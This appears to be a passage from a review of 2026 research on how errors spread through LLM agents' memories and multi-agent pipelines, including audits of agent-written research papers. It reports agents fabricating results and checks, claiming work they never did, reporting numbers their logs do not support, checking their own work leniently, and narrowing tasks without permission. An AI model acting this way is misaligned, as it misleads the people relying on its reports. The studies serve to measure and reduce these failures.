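Without an answer key, an agent may have to grade its own work before storing it. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. A wrong answer stored with a good grade is especially harmful because the agent will use it as an example of a correct answer.

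The researchers then tried to improve Haiku's grades. Adjusting them with GPT-5.4's grades raised their correlation with the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while using the average of three GPT models raised it to only 0.27. Using a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. The misses were again correlated, as the stronger GPT models tended to be wrong about the same answers as Haiku.

A short calculation shows why the overlap matters. Let b be the amount by which a stored grade is too high, and suppose the checker's error is βb plus unrelated noise. If the system moves the grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's, the remaining error is

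(1 − α(1 − β))b + α × noise

Moving halfway removes half of the inflation if the checker's errors are unrelated to the original ones (β = 0). If the checker repeats the original errors in full (β = 1), the adjustment removes none of the inflation and adds noise.

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested a fix called LUCID on an agent that writes database queries. LUCID lowers a memory entry's grade if its query crashes, returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or searches for a name that isn't in the question. About 90 per cent of the entries it flagged were wrong. On 1,534 questions, average accuracy over two runs was 52.4 per cent without memory, 54.0 with self-graded memory and 56.9 with LUCID. LUCID's gain over self-grading was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

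The same experiment provides estimates for the kind of memory model described earlier, in which some new errors are fresh and others are inherited. A new answer was wrong with a probability of about 0.32 + 0.38p, where p is the share of wrong entries among those the agent trusts. The agent approved 76 per cent of its wrong answers and 90 per cent of its right ones. With these values, p settles at 45 per cent in the model, close to the observed 42 per cent. If the agent inherited no errors, p would be 28 per cent. The match is weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction about a new agent would be, because the researchers estimated the rates from the same agent whose memory they were explaining.

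*ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses fewer resources and admits a fact only if the model is consistent about it. This reduced false entries by 20 to 62 per cent on real conversations, depending on the model. But a model can be consistently wrong. For example, if it reread the analyst's summary in the rice study ten times, it would probably find five regions every time.

### Errors that survive rewriting

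Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every action, which gives them a chance to remove old errors. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows one such summary through a simulated science task. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but still described the pot as containing the substance. This claim remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. Meanwhile, the summary again gave the wrong location for the agent. The researchers picked this case after the fact, so it shows that an error can persist despite contrary evidence, but not how often this happens.

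Choi, Jeong and colleagues also trained small models with four additional objectives. One penalised the model if a small change to the old summary caused a large change in its internal representation of the new one. This penalty might stop errors from carrying over from one summary to the next. Another objective trained the model to predict a signal related to reward, so that it would keep track of progress on the task. On unfamiliar science tasks, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.6 with the penalty and to 49.0 with reward prediction. With all four objectives together, it was 47.7.

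Neither result shows that the training removed errors from memory, because the researchers didn't count errors in the trained models' summaries. The same parameters controlled both the summaries and the agent's actions, so the models may just have become better at choosing what to do. A model could also remove errors by discarding old information in general, so Choi, Jeong and colleagues recommend also measuring how many true facts survive.

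### What a memory store has to keep

These remedies depend on the store keeping the original evidence. A checker can use it to recover a condition that a summary lost, but an agent that keeps only its latest summary has nothing to compare it with. The checker can find the relevant evidence from a record of each finding's source, but many systems retain this record poorly. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short histories. Most were better at recalling a current or previous value than at recalling its source, whether sources disagreed, or the order of events. Each time a model rewrites a finding, it also needs to keep the conditions under which the finding holds, such as "region A only" or "in the same run".

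A store also needs links between entries, so that retracting one can withdraw everything derived from it. In Wang, Duan and Sun (2026), *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, an agent checks items that depend on one another and publishes those that pass. A correct approval can become invalid after it is stored if something the item depends on fails. An agent that remembered facts without links between them published 62 per cent of the items affected by such failures. The researchers' system, Tether, records the exact versions each approval relied on and withdraws the approval if any of them fails. It published 0.3 per cent of the affected items, with 37 per cent fewer checks than verifying everything. Most of the tests used simulated histories that listed the dependencies alongside the approvals. Tether did worse when weaker models wrote the memory and missed some of the links.

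Finding the links between dependent memories is likely to be harder in research. Withdrawing the false rule that the rice agent inferred from its follow-up study would require a record that the planner had read the original false entry. *MemShift* (2026) cautions that a list of what an agent read only approximates what its conclusions depend on, since an agent can read an entry without using it. *PACMI* (2026), another method for withdrawing dependent memories, does not have to find the links in its tests because annotators supply them.

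Withdrawing too much is also a risk. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts each summary's sources so that deleting one source doesn't delete a summary that has others. But the surviving summary may still contain the false statement. The prototype *PLACEMEM* (2026) passes corrections on to summaries, indexes and stored facts, and marks them as unsafe to reuse.

| Remedy | What the store keeps or uses | What researchers have tested |
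|---|---|---|
| Wider evidence at admission (Liu and Zhao) | Original conversation and citations | Admission of 391 real entries |
| Neutral instructions for writing lessons (Nakayashiki) | The lesson, with an option to change nothing | One later choice, after random outcomes only |
| LUCID (Asadolahi and colleagues) | Every entry, with lower grades for suspect ones | Accuracy on database questions, in two runs |
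| Training objectives in *KEEPER* | The latest summary only | Task scores, but not whether errors persist |
| Tether (Wang, Duan and Sun) | The versions behind each approval | Withdrawal in simulated histories and on real software security notices |
| *PACMI* | Links between entries | Withdrawal with links supplied by annotators |

After withdrawing an entry, a system may have to write a replacement. *MemShift* treats this repair as a separate problem from detecting that the entry is out of date. A language model can make a new mistake when it rewrites a summary, even from corrected records, so the replacement has to go through admission again, with the same two risks as the original.

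## Studies that trace an error through a pipeline

An error has often passed through several agents before anyone stores it. Researchers trace its path by either planting an error or looking for one that is already there. To plant one in the rice study, they would change "one region" to "five regions" in the analyst's summary, let the later agents continue, and see whether the change reached the final report. To find an existing one, they would start with a report known to be false and read the log backwards until they reached the faulty script.

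Researchers who plant an error know what it is, where it entered and how the same pipeline behaves without it. They also don't have to wait for the error to occur naturally. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults in communication between agents are too rare or too dependent on timing to study by watching a live system. Researchers who work backwards from a failure study errors that agents really made, but they have to judge which one led to the failure.

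### An altered figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later agent sees only the text from the agent before it. A program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output for each of 140 questions with known answers, changing 346 figures in total. It raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

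Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. From this the analyst calculates an annual rise of 8.3 per cent, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. A rise of 8.3 per cent to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so costs actually fell by about 4 per cent. Correcting the original figure would no longer be enough to repair the report, because the growth rate and its explanation would still be wrong.

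They model this as a chain of four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative and an "invisible" error in an approved report. To measure how detection changes along the chain, they had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims in each agent's output without any reference values. They also used a program to compare the numbers in each output with the known answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's unaltered output.

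| Output examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the fall to the change of form, since a calculation or a story is harder to check than a raw number. But part of the fall may have occurred because later agents left out some of the altered figures. The percentages are shares of all 346 altered figures, including any that were left out, and a judge can't flag a missing number. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7 per cent of the altered figures were still in the final report. If the first pipeline lost a similar share, GPT-4o may have been as good at spotting the remaining figures at the end as it was at the start. This comparison is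 rough, because a judge can also flag a growth rate calculated from a figure that has since disappeared. Still, the 21-point fall probably overstates how much harder errors are to detect in prose.

The published results also omit how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged, so its detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to flag figures whether or not they are correct. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-397B, flagged 87.0 per cent of the altered figures in the researcher's output. Singh and Pawar project that its rate would fall to between 60 and 65 per cent by the last stage, but they didn't test this.

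### Checks at each handoff and a check at the end

The later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs. Every check was a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Result | No check | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
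| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment can't establish this, because the handoff checks could pass corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only detect errors. Since the final check didn't change the report, the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns presumably comes from random variation between runs. The large difference is between the pipeline that corrects errors and the two that don't. To isolate timing, the final check would need to correct the report using the same reference values. It would have had many errors to correct, since the program in the first experiment flagged 67.1 per cent of the altered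 figures in finished reports.

The handoff checks seemed to make the reports less consistent. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the next agent removed the false value without adding the right one. But the size of this effect is uncertain, because the scores of the two pipelines that made no corrections also differed by 0.28.

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the altered figures. Singh and Pawar's model multiplies the shares that escape each check:

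0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This calculation predicts that the three checks together will catch 89 per cent of the errors and miss about 11 per cent. They actually caught 76.9 per cent, and the second and third checks added only 1.5 points, or about five figures, to what the first had caught. The checks missed some of the same errors, as the model reviewers reading code did. All three used the same matching program, so a number in a format it couldn't convert could get past them all. Singh and Pawar compare their predicted 11 per cent with the 16.2 per cent of figures that survived, but the comparable figure is the 23.1 per cent that no check flagged, because some of those errors disappeared only when later agents left them out.

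The third check also did better than its 10.7 per cent rate suggests, because that rate is again a share of all 346 figures. Only 24.6 per cent of them, about 85, were still in the text when the check ran, and it flagged 37 of those. The rate therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that nearly 90 per cent of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative.

The results support checking raw figures early when reference values exist. A system could keep the source value of any number it copies from a filing, but a new result, such as the effect of warm nights in the rice study, has no reference value, so checking it would mean rerunning the analysis. The experiment didn't test errors below 5 per cent, and the checks ignored differences of up to 2 per cent. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small or old by current standards, and newer models might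 flag more of the figures they receive.

### What a later agent can see

Early checks might work better simply because the sources are still available. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of information by keeping a planted error the same and changing what the later agents could see. Their pipeline solved 120 arithmetic word problems in four stages. The error was a false intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output.

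When each later stage saw only the output before it, Qwen3-14B answered 21 per cent of the problems correctly. Showing the original problem to the next stage raised this to 53 per cent, and showing it to all three later stages raised it to 60 per cent. Accuracy also rose for the other three models. To rule out the longer prompt as the cause, the researchers replaced words in the problem with blanks, and accuracy fell as they replaced more of them.

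They also added an inspector agent to the pipeline. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it couldn't. Without the problem, the inspector changed no results for the two Qwen models. When the pipeline contained no planted error, this inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 13. Giving agents all the earlier outputs instead of the problem didn't help, since those outputs included the error.

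These findings suggest that a late check can work if it has the right information, though Bu and colleagues didn't compare early and late inspectors. For three of the four models, a single direct call beat the pipeline even when no error was planted. The models were small, and most agent frameworks pass on more information than this pipeline did. A school problem contains everything needed to solve it again, whereas the evidence against the false claim in the rice study is in the log.

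The damage from an error also depends on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent system that answered questions requiring several facts. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. When only one agent received the error, the others still had correct evidence. A false entry in a summary that all agents read is closer to the case where the error was in the shared input.

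### When repeating an error means disputing it

Tracing studies can overcount errors if they treat every mention of a false value as acceptance of it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes this mistake in the author's own work. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When all agents could read one another's messages, the average share of facts that a model judge marked as contradicted rose from 29 to 55 per cent. Rodrigues had interpreted a similar rise in earlier runs as errors spreading between agents.

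The judge had counted every statement that conflicted with the facts as an error, including warnings that the booking record named the wrong city. Three other models then relabelled the outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. With the new labels, the increase in asserted errors disappeared. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim. No human has checked the new labels yet. In another set of runs, with Llama agents, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination.

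Singh and Pawar's measure of survival, which searches the report for the altered number, may have the same weakness. A sentence that questioned the $71.2 billion figure would count as a surviving error. The measure can also miss errors, because a report that drops the figure but keeps the 8.3 per cent rise would count as repaired.

### From a failed run back to the first fault

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked backwards through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to answer questions by searching the web or using tools. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, then recorded each later step that reused that fault.

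One of the paper's examples, from a separate collection, shows how such a chain can form. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer.

In the 95 failed runs, the median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through and passed through five recorded hops before it produced a visible symptom. In 42 per cent of the runs, an agent had adequate information but made a bad decision. In another 26 per cent, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. In 11 per cent, an agent misread or dropped an observation.

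The log often contained evidence against the error before the run failed. This happened in 68 runs, but agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of them. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the fault would probably have recurred if the agent had been restored to an earlier state.

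Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which largely explains why no response worked. A run in which an agent removed the fault would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. Their figures therefore can't be used to determine how often detection leads to repair in general, or whether agents use contradicting evidence more often in successful runs, which would be the useful comparison.

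The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the paper does not report that people checked its records. Claude placed the fault within one step of an existing human label in 59 per cent of the 88 runs that had one, but in only 45 per cent of the longer runs. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the human labels mark the mistake that decided the outcome, which may come after the first fault.

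A plain text search, which doesn't depend on the annotator's judgment, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed 21 of those failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Using these runs to study how agents' errors spread would therefore partly measure a software fault.

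### Runs that recover

Studies that include successful runs give a better picture of how often agents recover. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. Agents still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of those runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 per cent of them.

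Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended heavily on feedback. In their reasoning, software agents overlooked 76 per cent of their first mistakes, but they still solved the task 72 per cent of the time because failing tests often exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved the task only 19 per cent of the time. Agents analysing biological data had trouble both noticing and fixing mistakes, though the study included only 102 of their runs.

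A software agent's next step was wrong after 3 per cent of correct steps and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Error propagation would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because wrong steps would cluster in the hard ones. About 43 per cent of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. A method that assigns every failure to one early fault, as Wang and colleagues' does, may therefore explain some runs more simply than the log supports.

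The first mistake is also hard to locate. The best of six frontier models found it in 27 per cent of software runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs, so faults identified only by a model warrant caution. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, the decisive fault came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13 per cent of runs, and a new method did so in 24 per cent.

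Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their labels, and it located mistakes better than the frontier models did. When they used it to choose among several attempts at biological data analysis, the success rate rose from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent. The model's training data included no runs from that field, so the skill carried over to a new one, but the gain was small.

Because errors can take time to become visible, there may be little time left to intervene. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made the decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the agent never recovered after that point, so an outside check might still have helped.

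Researchers can avoid judging long logs if they have an answer key for every stage. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had a planner, an executor and a critic each answer the same multiple-choice question. Most errors in the final answers began with the planner. The critics' reported repair rates were 2.7 to 5.2 per cent, and their rates of spoiling a correct answer were 0.25 to 1.9 per cent. The study used older models, and a research plan rarely has one correct answer to score against.

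### Errors in the plans and summaries of research agents

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in systems much closer to the rice agent: six agents that search the web and write reports, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They reconstructed the agents' repeated cycles of planning, searching and summarising from the steps visible to users. They split the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims, and used models to check each one.

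A planning error can lead to a report that is accurate but answers the wrong question. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs may search for jobs of any kind. The five agents with visible plans neglected 4 to 28 per cent of the requirements in the users' questions. Summarising introduced other errors. Across all six agents, 10 to 15 per cent of claims had no support in the retrieved material, and another 7 to 21 per cent cited documents that didn't support them.

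Some of these errors became premises for later work. Zhan and colleagues linked a later error to an earlier one when the earlier claim implied it or when an action relied on the earlier claim. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the run. For Salesforce's open-source agent, more errors came late.

The paper describes this as a domino effect, but only 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim. The two results are compatible because the chains can include a false claim that the agent merely repeats in its report, while the percentage counts only new actions based on such claims. Even a low percentage can matter in a long run, since one affected action could send the whole investigation in the wrong direction. The researchers tested their method on runs that averaged about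 155 actions, where these rates would mean between zero and about three affected actions per run.

As a run went on, agents also used fewer of the passages they retrieved, even when the later passages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents settle on early findings and neglect later evidence, which would make an early mistake more likely to persist. But some of the later passages may have repeated what the agent already knew.

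These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the 100 questions were chosen to provoke errors. The researchers selected 75 questions on which two other agents had made especially many errors, and altered another 25 so that no answer satisfied all the conditions. Google's agent never identified the altered questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent identified 80 per cent of them, but it also failed all 25 comparable questions that did have answers. People checked the scoring method on 20 runs, but the researchers used the same runs to improve it, so the low final disagreement isn't independent evidence of its accuracy.

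### How common such errors are in use

An experiment with planted errors measures what happens once an error exists, but the share of false figures in ordinary reports also depends on how often agents make such errors. If 5 per cent of extracted figures were wrong and 60 per cent of those survived, 3 per cent of the extracted figures would reach the report as errors. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, the same survival rate would give 0.3 per cent. Singh and Pawar measured survival but not the initial error rate, and their survival rate may not apply to errors that agents make themselves.

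Natural errors can also be harder to detect than inserted ones. Inserting an error into a finished text can leave the correct value elsewhere in the text, as in the DiscoveryAgent experiment, and the contradiction can reveal the error. An agent that misreads a unit may repeat the mistake in every related figure, leaving no such contradiction.

Collections of failed runs have a different gap, because they exclude runs that look successful, such as the rice study. Rahman and colleagues found real cases where agents fabricated a result instead of computing it and still passed the final test. To estimate how common such errors are, researchers need a random audit of both apparent successes and failures, like the one Gusev and Bernal Neira propose.

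## Audits of papers and reports written by research agents

Auditing every paper that a group of agents produced avoids the bias of studying only failed runs. The auditors compare the claims in each paper with its code, logs and data. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most detailed audit so far.

### Follow-up studies to 15 papers

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies, so the agents had no answer to copy. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description stating all the conditions. It had to run the experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs.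 It could use the internet and had no time limit.

Lee and colleagues turned the conditions into criteria for a grader. The integrity criteria cover whether the paper describes the work honestly, such as whether its numbers match the logs. The others cover whether the required files are present and whether the study meets the scientist's standard. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. No paper met all the criteria, and 114 failed at least one integrity criterion.

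| Agent | Papers that met every integrity criterion (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

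In 90 papers the text didn't match the code or the procedure, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the published verdicts and gives examples of the mismatches. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. These errors are of the same kind as the five regions in the rice study, but some are much smaller, and all count equally toward the total of 114.

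The count is also high because a single fault fails a paper. Each paper faced about 18 integrity criteria, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues' figures. An agent that met each criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 18 in 15 per cent of its papers. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90 per cent of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra had 13 passing papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had 9 each. The other six agents still had none, so the three best agents' lead doesn't depend on requiring papers to meet every criterion.

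No paper fully met the scientist's standard, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, contained everything the task required. The most common gap was in the supporting files, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments or a log for each training run.

### How the agents checked their own work

Every agent worked in a critique loop. When an agent ended its session, a program restarted it in the same workspace and had it assess its submission. The loop stopped once the agent judged the work complete, or after five rounds. Lee and colleagues added it because agents in early tests often stopped before completing a submission.

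To find out why so many faults remained, the researchers inspected the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its work too leniently. It either treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepted a result despite evidence against it. All six exceptions were among the 12 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The published list of inspected runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents with the best integrity results. The figure of 58 counts runs with at least one lenient check and doesn't measure the share of checks that were lenient. Claude Opus 5 searched the logs for this and two other behaviours, and three of the researchers then reviewed its findings. They initially disagreed on 36 of 192 decisions, which they resolved by discussion.

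In one run by Claude Fable 5, a check for missing experiments failed to detect four because it relied on an incomplete list. The agent had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check whether every experiment had finished, and this program took its list of expected experiments from the launch script. It found an output for each of the 41 experiments on the list and reported "41/41", with nothing missing. In later reviews, the agent relied on this result without comparing the list with its plan.

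The program worked correctly and checked real files, but it took its list of expected experiments from the script that contained the mistake. A checker that used the original plan instead would have found the four missing experiments.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 caught more errors in a later review because it changed how it checked. At first it searched the paper for formatting errors and leftover words such as "placeholder", found none, and reported that every check had passed. Later it read the whole text and noticed that a table listed 17 features of a method that used 27. By its own count, it found nine substantive errors in two such readings that the searches had missed. It corrected the table, but the paper still broke a rule about where the full description of the method had to appear.

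Lee and colleagues also found that agents gave up on an unmet requirement in 34 runs and reduced the scope of the work without permission in 21. These behaviours don't necessarily make a paper unreliable. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed a target for data efficiency and did worse than the existing method on three other materials. It reported these results and finished the paper, so the study didn't achieve what the scientist wanted, but it didn't mislead readers about these results.

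### GPT-6 Astra as contestant and judge

GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing agent, graded all 135 papers, including its own 15, so it may have favoured its own work. It graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

Lee and colleagues measured the judge's consistency by comparing repeated gradings of 52 papers. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5 per cent of the papers, compared with 69.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Because a consistent judge can still be wrong, they also asked the original papers' authors to review follow-ups by three agents without knowing which agent had written each one.

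| What the experts commented on | Criticisms | Share the grading criteria covered | Agreement on those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the study met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This test starts from the experts' criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the judge missed but not ones that it reported in error. A judge that was much too strict could therefore do very well. The experts also didn't check the papers against the logs, and the integrity verdicts depend on that check. The three agents were Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test included no papers by GPT-6 Astra and can't show whether it favoured its own papers when judging.

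Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide better evidence on that question because they had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges disagreed about 8 papers. Opus 5.5 would probably have failed fewer than 114 papers if it had graded the full set. No expert resolved the disagreements, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate.

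Both judges, however, ranked the developers in the same order. GPT-6 Astra failed papers by OpenAI's two agents on 3.5 per cent of the integrity criteria, and Opus 5.5 failed them on 1.3 per cent. The figures were 16.7 and 8.1 per cent for Anthropic's agents, and 27.6 and 23.9 per cent for the open-weight models. Favouritism is unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra ranked OpenAI's agents first, because Opus 5.5, a competitor's model, was more lenient towards them. The gap between the judges, in percentage points, was largest for Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to tell whether Opus 5.5 favoured them or the difference was chance.

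### Numbers without the right source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then asked where the unsupported numbers in these papers came from. They took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for each in the agent's result files. Of the 211 that reported a result, 158 had the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment or a standard deviation that the paper presented as an average. The remaining 6 had no source in the files. The researchers conclude that unsupported numbers are usually real numbers that the agent misattributed, and are seldom invented.

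The researchers' own data cast doubt on that conclusion, because result files contain so many numbers that a wrong value will often match one by chance. To measure this, they deliberately made numbers from the papers wrong by changing the last decimal place by 7. About 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the papers, 47 (89 per cent) had a match, roughly the share one would expect if the agents had made them all up.

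Some cases look like misattribution. One agent reported an accuracy measure of 0.9992 for its own method, but its files gave that figure for the method it was meant to improve on. Another paper said a method increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, and the matching number came from a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The study establishes that these numbers lack support from the experiments they describe, but not how the agents arrived at them.

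The same problem affects any program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files. Such a test accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the label of the matching entry. It certifies the number if enough of the words match the label and none of ten slightly different values has an equally good match. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the files contained that value under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It didn't certify a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting.

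Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others also had the right source, so readers can rely on a certificate but can't infer an error from a missing one. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 per cent of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Among numbers not used to tune the program, the two agreed on 52, of which 51 were correct.

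The researchers ran the program on 99 of the papers. It certified 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8 and 17 per cent of every other agent's. The program contains no language model, so it can't favour a developer, and its results are further evidence that the ranking isn't just favouritism. However, it finished only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

Claude Opus 5.5 had only 14 per cent of its numbers certified, much worse than we would expect from its integrity score. This may be because the judge had only two or three criteria per paper about the source of numbers, so it mostly looked at headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those more carefully than the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of its numbers to confirm it.

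### Statements in Kosmos reports

An audit can also check whether a statement is true, not only whether it matches the agent's files. Mitchener and colleagues did this for 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, the system that plans its work from a shared summary of findings. Outside scientists checked the statements without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. Overall accuracy was 79.4 per cent, but it varied widely between kinds of statement. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

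| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | How the scientists checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | Ran their own analysis of the same data |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | Searched for published evidence |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | Judged whether it followed from a summary of the results |

In one of the rejected analyses, Kosmos reported a strong and statistically significant correlation between a type of membrane fat and the compound carnosine in mice. The scientist who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Tracing Kosmos's claim to its notebook would probably not have revealed the error.

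The figure for interpretations is probably too favourable, because the scientists were told to assume that the underlying results were correct. A sound inference from a false result therefore counted as accurate. One rejected interpretation concerned a type of fat whose share was 31 per cent in cooled mice and 30 per cent in warm ones. Kosmos described the difference as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes. The scientist doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially since the share in untreated mice fell in between. With only 19 interpretations in the sample, the true accuracy could be from about 35 to 80 per cent.

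A discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 statements. At 79.4 per cent accuracy, around five of them would be wrong, and if errors were independent, all 25 would be right only 0.3 per cent of the time. This helps to reconcile the Kosmos audit with the much worse results of *Into the Unknown*, because an agent can get most of its statements right and still produce almost no papers without a fault.

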